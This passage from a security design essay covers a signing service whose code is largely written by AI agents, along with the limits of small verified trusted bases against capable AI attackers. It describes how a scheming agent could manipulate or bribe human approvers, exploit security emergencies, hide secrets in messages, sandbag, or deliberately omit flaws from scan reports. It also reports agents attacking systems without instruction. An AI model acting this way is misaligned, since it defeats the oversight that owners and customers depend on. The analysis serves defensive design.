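Summaries are another weak point. An agent might describe a patch as "fixes an overflow in the archive reader", which is true, and leave out a second change. People who read only the summary are approving a description instead of the patch, which was also the flaw in Jing's first version. If both approvers rely on the same summary, both miss what it omits, and the second approval adds almost nothing.

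Approvers therefore need a reading tool that the agent does not control. A short, fixed program can compare the new source with the last approved version, display every difference, mark invisible characters and sign the hash of exactly what it compared. The approvers can still read the agent's explanation, preferably after reading the code. The tool and the computer that runs it are in the trusted base, because a false display could lead both approvers to approve the wrong source.

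### The complete signing service

The table combines the parts. The "owners' quorum" is any three of five people, none of whom approve releases, following Clark and Wilson's rule that those who certify a procedure should not run it. "Trusted" refers to the integrity policy, under which the service signs a binary only if two people have approved its source and four rebuilders have reproduced the binary.

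| Part | Who writes it | Who can change it | Trusted? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product source code | Agents | Agents propose, two approvers accept | No, but approvers have to catch its flaws | Human reading |
| Approvers | – | Owners' quorum | Any two together | Separate keys in hardware that each person holds |
| Approvers' reading tool | People | Owners' quorum | Yes | Short enough to read in full |
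| Signing rule | Agents may draft it | Owners' quorum | Yes | Human reading, proved consequences, tests with deliberate faults |
| Key store program | Agents | Owners' quorum, with a new proof | Yes, but its authors are not | Proof about the binary |
| Proof checkers and hardware model | People and agents | Owners' quorum | Yes | Several checkers, one with its own proof; tests on real chips |
| seL4 and its start-up code | Mostly people | Owners' quorum | Yes | Published proofs, human reading of the unproved parts |
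| Network driver and request queue | Agents | Agents | Only for availability | Access capabilities, limits on direct memory access |
| Compilers | Outside developers | Owners' quorum | Yes, if four rebuilders use the same one | Diverse double-compiling |
| Five rebuilders | People write a fixed script | Five separate administrators | Any four together | Matching hashes |
| Three signing devices | Three chipmakers | Owners' quorum, for firmware | Any two together | Attestation, laboratory tests |
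| Lists of approvers, rebuilders and accepted measurements | Agents may draft changes | Owners' quorum, after a day's public notice | Yes | Public log |
| Update program on customers' machines | Agents | A signed release | Yes, for the customers | Proof or full human reading |
| Model that reviews patches | An AI company | Owners' quorum | Only for availability | People can overrule it |
| Status page | Agents | Agents | No | Read-only access |

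Agents write or draft more than half of these parts, but the only ones they can change alone are the network driver, the request queue and the status page. The weakest point, which the quorums do not cover, is that the three signing devices have different chips but run the same key store program under the same rule. A mistake in the rule, or a false proof that every checker accepts, would affect all three at once. The owners could have a different model write a second program, but both programs would still follow the same rule.

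### One emergency patch

Suppose an agent discovers that attackers can use a specially made archive file to take over customers' machines, and it writes a 20-line fix. To judge the fix, the approvers have to read 150 lines, including the surrounding code. At 100 lines an hour, that takes an hour and a half. Also suppose that a build takes an hour and that the on-call approvers need half an hour to get to their desks.

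| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent submits the patch, the rebuilders start work and the approvers get an alert |
| 0:30 | Two approvers start reading, each with their own tool |
| 1:00 | At least four rebuilders report the same hash |
| 2:00 | Both approvers sign the hash of the source |
| 2:05 | Two devices check the approvals and reports, then sign; the signatures enter the public log and the update goes out |

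A service that signed whatever its agents built would have taken an hour and five minutes, so the safeguards added one hour. Human reading accounts for most of the wait, and a 1,000-line patch would take ten hours to read. The rebuilders add no delay because they work while people read. Signing takes five minutes after approval, well within the availability policy's one-hour limit.

A flaw in the key store takes longer to fix. If the signing rule stays the same, an agent has to repair the proof, which took a little over half an hour for a typical xv6 update. The new program's measurement then needs approval from a quorum of the owners and a day's public notice. The owners can waive the notice, or disconnect the devices and wait. Disconnecting the devices prevents them from signing anything malicious, but also from signing an urgent patch for customers.

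The owners can shorten the most dangerous wait by signing a fallback in advance, as happens at the root key ceremony. When the approvers approve a release, they also approve a second version with the riskiest features, such as the archive reader, switched off. Its version number is just above the release's, so customers' machines will accept it, and just below the next patch's. When someone finds a flaw in one of those features, an agent can publish the fallback within minutes, without new approval. If the agent misuses this power, customers lose the features until the next release.

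## Does a small trusted base hold against an AI that attacks better than people defend?

The signing service's design stops agents from changing the rules it enforces. But the service still consists of code, hardware and people, and an agent needs a flaw in only one of them. Critics of the approach argue that a sufficiently capable AI will find a flaw in whatever confines it.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues report in *SoK* (2026) that agents from several AI companies attacked outside systems that year that nobody had told them to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure it examined to a large shared service and to checks that did not cover every way out. On this view, the agents bypassed the reference monitor rather than defeating it. This explanation fits the facts, but it was worked out afterwards, and the paper concedes that confinement is hard to build when it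 depends on large general-purpose services. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found no source that had tested any of them against an AI attacker.

In a simple model, a trusted base contains an average of λ flaws that break the policy, and an attacker finds each one with probability *q*. If flaws are independent, the attacker finds none with probability e^(−λ*q*). The table uses the earlier rough estimates of λ, which are 0.05 for a base of ten thousand lines and 200 for one the size of Linux.

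| Share of flaws the attacker finds | Chance that the small base holds | Chance that the large base holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 82% |
| 1% | 99.95% | 14% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 0.0000002% |
| 100% | 95% | Practically zero |

A more skilled attacker soon defeats the large base but cannot push the small one's chance of holding below 95%, because there is at least a 95% chance that it has no flaws to find. The critics' best answer is that λ covers only known kinds of flaw. A more capable attacker might discover a new kind, such as a mathematical shortcut or a physical effect in the hardware, which would mean λ was too low.

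### What AI has found in each kind of target

AI has found many flaws in large unverified systems. LWN's *Firefox* relays an announcement that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) credits AI with finding every vulnerability announced in one January release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. VentureBeat lists a flaw that could let a guest system corrupt its host's memory in a virtual machine monitor, a type of software that companies use to confine agents.

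Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 public vulnerability records across all software from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. Few records list the tool used to find the flaw, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from AI.

Small size alone does not protect code. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for flaws in three open roots of trust: Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. One agent examined each file, a reviewer tried to reject its findings, and another agent wrote tests to trigger the flaws that remained. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fairly cheap model.

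| Code | Lines | Findings that maintainers confirmed | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, main firmware | 12,500 | 24 over three scans, including repeats | $180 |
| Caliptra, controller start-up and update code | 12,800 | 9 | $114 |
| Caliptra, code that derives identities | 14,300 | 0 | $39 |
| OpenTitan, first changeable boot stage | 1,300 | 3 | $47 |
| OpenTitan, top level of the chip design | 23,500 | 5 | $146 |
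| OpenPRoT, platform services | 7,800 | 10 | $60 |

Three flaws in 1,300 lines of OpenTitan code is 2.3 per thousand lines, even though its developers run more than 40,000 tests every night. Some of the findings are missing protections against physical attack, which an agent could not exploit through software alone. Finding no flaws in Caliptra's identity code is weak evidence that the code is sound, because a scan can miss issues. When the same model scanned Caliptra's main firmware five times, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan.

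Microkernels without proofs have failed too. Heiser mentions critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on them: QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

The record for verified code is much better. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against the verified compression library lean-zip and found no memory errors in the proved code. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a similar attack on zlib, the ordinary C library. The model wrote test programs for a dozen entry points and found bugs that appear only when the operating system is slow to accept output, which existing fuzzing of zlib had not tested. The two experiments used different models and methods, so they are not a controlled comparison.

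The flaws that Anthropic reported in seL4 in 2026 do not contradict its proofs, because they were in unverified configurations or in code outside the proofs. An earlier release that year fixed a flaw that did affect verified configurations. On some Arm processors, the kernel failed to save and restore one register properly when it switched between programs, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The seL4 Foundation rated its severity as medium. This flaw does not contradict the proofs either, because, as the Foundation explains, they assume correct switching.

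The strength of this evidence depends on how hard anyone tried, and the seL4 Foundation gives no figure for Anthropic's effort. OpenAI's $1.2 million search of Linux cost about 3 cents per line, and the same money spent on a ten-thousand-line kernel would be $120 per line. A fair test would give the same models that budget and reward them for contradicting a theorem, but nobody has published such a test.

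A search that finds few or no vulnerabilities in a program proves little about how many remain. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reports that Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs. AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, reports that its own system found six curl vulnerabilities after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

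Hardware that makes flaws harder to exploit has a mixed record. CHERI is a processor design that attaches limits to every memory address a program holds. Davis (2026) reports in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that it mitigated a FreeBSD flaw an AI had found. Apple spent five years on a different protection, but Witts (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* that a small team working with Mythos bypassed it in under a week.

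### If someone can forge signatures

A proof about the key store's code assumes that nobody can forge the signatures that code checks. MacDonald and colleagues assume the same about the roots of trust they scanned. The mathematics behind cryptography can also fail, although VentureBeat describes the cryptographic flaws that Mythos found in the spring of 2026 as bugs in the code that implements the mathematics, not attacks on the mathematics itself.

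Rainbow, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, reached the final round of the US competition to choose new standards. *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (Ward Beullens, 2022) describes an attack that recovers the private key at the lowest of the scheme's proposed security levels. The attack takes 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop.

A mathematical shortcut can greatly reduce an attacker's work. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving the strength of a scheme designed to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps leaves an attacker only 2⁶⁴ steps, far fewer than half. A million processor cores, each performing a billion steps per second, would take about ten million billion years to perform 2¹²⁸ steps and five hours to perform 2⁶⁴. Even many years of expert review can miss a serious weakness, as happened with Rainbow, a signature scheme that had been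 public since 2005.

The owners of the signing service therefore cannot rule out an undiscovered weakness in the signature schemes they use. The table shows what such a weakness would put at risk.

| Signature | What a forger could do |
|---|---|
| Approvers' signatures on source code | Get unreviewed code through the signing rule |
| Rebuilders' reports | Pass off an altered binary as a match |
| Signatures on firmware | Get malicious firmware past secure boot |
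| Attestation reports | Imitate a machine that runs the approved program |
| Witnesses' signatures on the log | Show a victim a false version of the log |
| Signatures on releases | Install any program on customers' machines |

The last forgery is the worst because the attacker never has to interact with the service. The access capabilities inside seL4 would be unaffected, since the kernel enforces them without cryptography.

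Hash-based signatures require fewer mathematical assumptions. Before signing a single bit, the signer picks two random numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and publishes their hashes. The signer reveals *x*₀ to sign a 0 and *x*₁ to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published hash, but a forger who wants to sign the other bit has to reverse the hash.

Signing the 256-bit hash of a release takes 256 such pairs. Each set of pairs can safely sign only one message, so the signer prepares many sets and joins them in a hash tree with a single public root, like the tree in a transparency log.

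The signing service already relies on a hash function to identify releases, measure firmware and build its log, so these signatures add little to what it must trust. With 32-byte numbers, the revealed values in this simple version take up 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters for a software release of many megabytes.

The owners also have to be able to replace a signature scheme, and they have to do it before anyone breaks the old one. They sign the update that installs the new scheme with the old one, so after a break, customers' machines could not tell the owners' update from a forger's. The owners can avoid this problem by using a different scheme on each of the service's three signing devices and having customers' machines require two of the three signatures. A forger who breaks one scheme would still lack a second signature,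 and the owners could use the other two schemes to sign an update that replaces the broken one.

An agent that can change which algorithm a system uses could switch it back to a weak scheme. The setting that selects the algorithm therefore belongs in the trusted base, under the control of the owners' quorum. The code in a chip's ROM cannot change, which makes it a good place for hash-based signatures.

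### Timing and memory faults

Proofs about software rely on an idealised model of the machine, which omits some effects of real hardware. Meltdown and Spectre exploit such effects, and seL4's developers added defences against them in 2018 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release*, 2018). Both attacks rely on the processor running some instructions before checking whether it should. The processor discards the results, but leaves traces in its caches that another program can detect by timing its own memory accesses. The attacks work even if every line of the kernel is correct. A more recent attack, Pixnapping, let a malicious Android app read another app's display pixel by pixel through a side channel in the graphics processor, according to LWN's *Weekly Edition for October 30, 2025* (2025).

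The danger of a slow leak depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes, while a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years. Limiting the rate of outgoing data can therefore protect weights, but it does little to protect keys. The key store can close one timing channel by holding every reply until a fixed time has passed.

Rowhammer breaks a different assumption, that a bit in memory changes only when something writes to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh it many times a second. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, neighbouring rows can leak enough charge before the next refresh to flip some of their bits.

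seL4's integrity theorem assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. A hostile driver could stay within its own memory, obey every rule of the kernel, and still flip a bit in the page tables that determine what it may access. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but an attacker may be able to cause several at once.

This is a weakness in any design that runs an agent's network driver on the same small computer as the key store. The designers could move the driver to a second computer and connect the two computers with a simple serial line. Separate hardware costs more, but it gives some protection against undiscovered effects, because many such effects require the attacker and the victim to share a chip.

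### Persuasion, bribery and haste

No proof covers the people who approve releases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists ordinary human failures, such as a user who misunderstands a permission prompt or an administrator who sets a policy too loosely. A capable agent could deliberately cause these failures.

An agent that works with the same approvers every day has time to earn their trust, as Jia Tan did with the developers of xz. The owners can require agents to make all their arguments to approvers in a written record that every approver can read. This stops an agent from telling two approvers different things, though it doesn't make the arguments less persuasive.

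An agent with access to money could bribe approvers or pay an outsider to do it. Suppose it has corrupted three people in a pool of 20. If it can choose its two approvers, it succeeds every time. If a trusted program picks two at random after each submission, the chance that both are corrupt is (3/20) × (2/19), or about 1.6%. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 55%. Random selection therefore works only if honest approvers recognise a malicious patch and the owners act on their reports.

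Real security emergencies are now common, so an agent can exploit haste without inventing one. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Mythos Preview turned public browser fixes into working attacks within hours. A company that delays a patch to read it may leave its customers exposed, and a scheming agent could time its own patch to coincide with a real crisis. A fallback signed in advance lets approvers switch off the vulnerable feature and then read the patch slowly.

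### Better models, better defenders or better limits

Some researchers would rather work on making models trustworthy, so that they do not attack the systems that confine them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls reduce performance and usefulness. But a model's behaviour can vary between runs, and attackers can craft a single input that gets past both a model and a second model guarding it.

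If enforcement works, owners can also add a prohibition to the system-level rules without weakening the earlier ones, whereas retraining a model to fix one failure may bring back another. This is a strong argument against relying on training alone, but not against research that would let people establish whether a model is honest.

Others expect AI to favour defenders, who can scan their own code before attackers see it. The announcement of Firefox's 271 fixes was titled "The zero-days are numbered". Lbath and colleagues found some support for this view. The number of vulnerability records that vendors issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while the number from third parties rose 1.6-fold. The median time between a vulnerability's public record and its listing as exploited has stayed between two and five days since 2022, so attacks have not visibly sped up.

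Repair is the weak point in defence. In the programmes that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk. Attackers can also expect to get models that match the restricted ones, because openly downloadable models reach the security scores of closed models about eight months later.

Defenders have the best chance where the code is small and its owners can fix it themselves, which is a reason to shrink the trusted base even if AI favours defence. An AI company that confines its own agents faces a further difficulty, because its best defender may be a copy of the model it is trying to confine.

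The case for system-level limits holds whichever of these forecasts is right. An honest model can still make mistakes or follow an instruction that an outsider planted, and good defenders still need something to limit the damage until a patch arrives.

The evidence for particular limits is uneven, though. Lbath and colleagues call the evidence for memory-safe programming languages strong, because memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They found advice to use least privilege, but no measurements of its effect. The argument for giving agents little authority therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what an attacker could do, and the benefit of limiting a capable AI's authority remains unmeasured.

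### Harm within granted permissions

Even a flawless trusted base enforces only its policy, so an agent could still do harm that the policy allows. An agent that writes product code could make the product slightly worse without violating the signing rule. One that answers customers could give them bad advice, and one that does research could do it badly on purpose. An agent that may send messages to outsiders could hide a secret in an ordinary bug report. Tighter permissions reduce some of these harms, but an agent with no permission to do anything harmful would often be unable to do its job.

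An agent that scans the trusted base for flaws could leave one out of its report, to use later or pass on to another agent, and this is especially hard to detect. The owners could plant flaws and count how many the agent reports, but honest systems also miss many. In a test with 34 known bugs in Caliptra's firmware, MacDonald and colleagues' agents found 18 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The pipeline's own review stages then wrongly dismissed eight of those 18, and a deliberate dismissal would have looked the same as these mistakes.

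Comparing models from different companies would not expose a model that hid a flaw either. When MacDonald and colleagues ran three models on Caliptra's main firmware, 36 of the 44 distinct issues left open were each reported by only one model, so it is normal for a model not to report an issue that another finds. But a second model might find the flaw that the first concealed, and the owners could then fix it without learning whether the first had lied.
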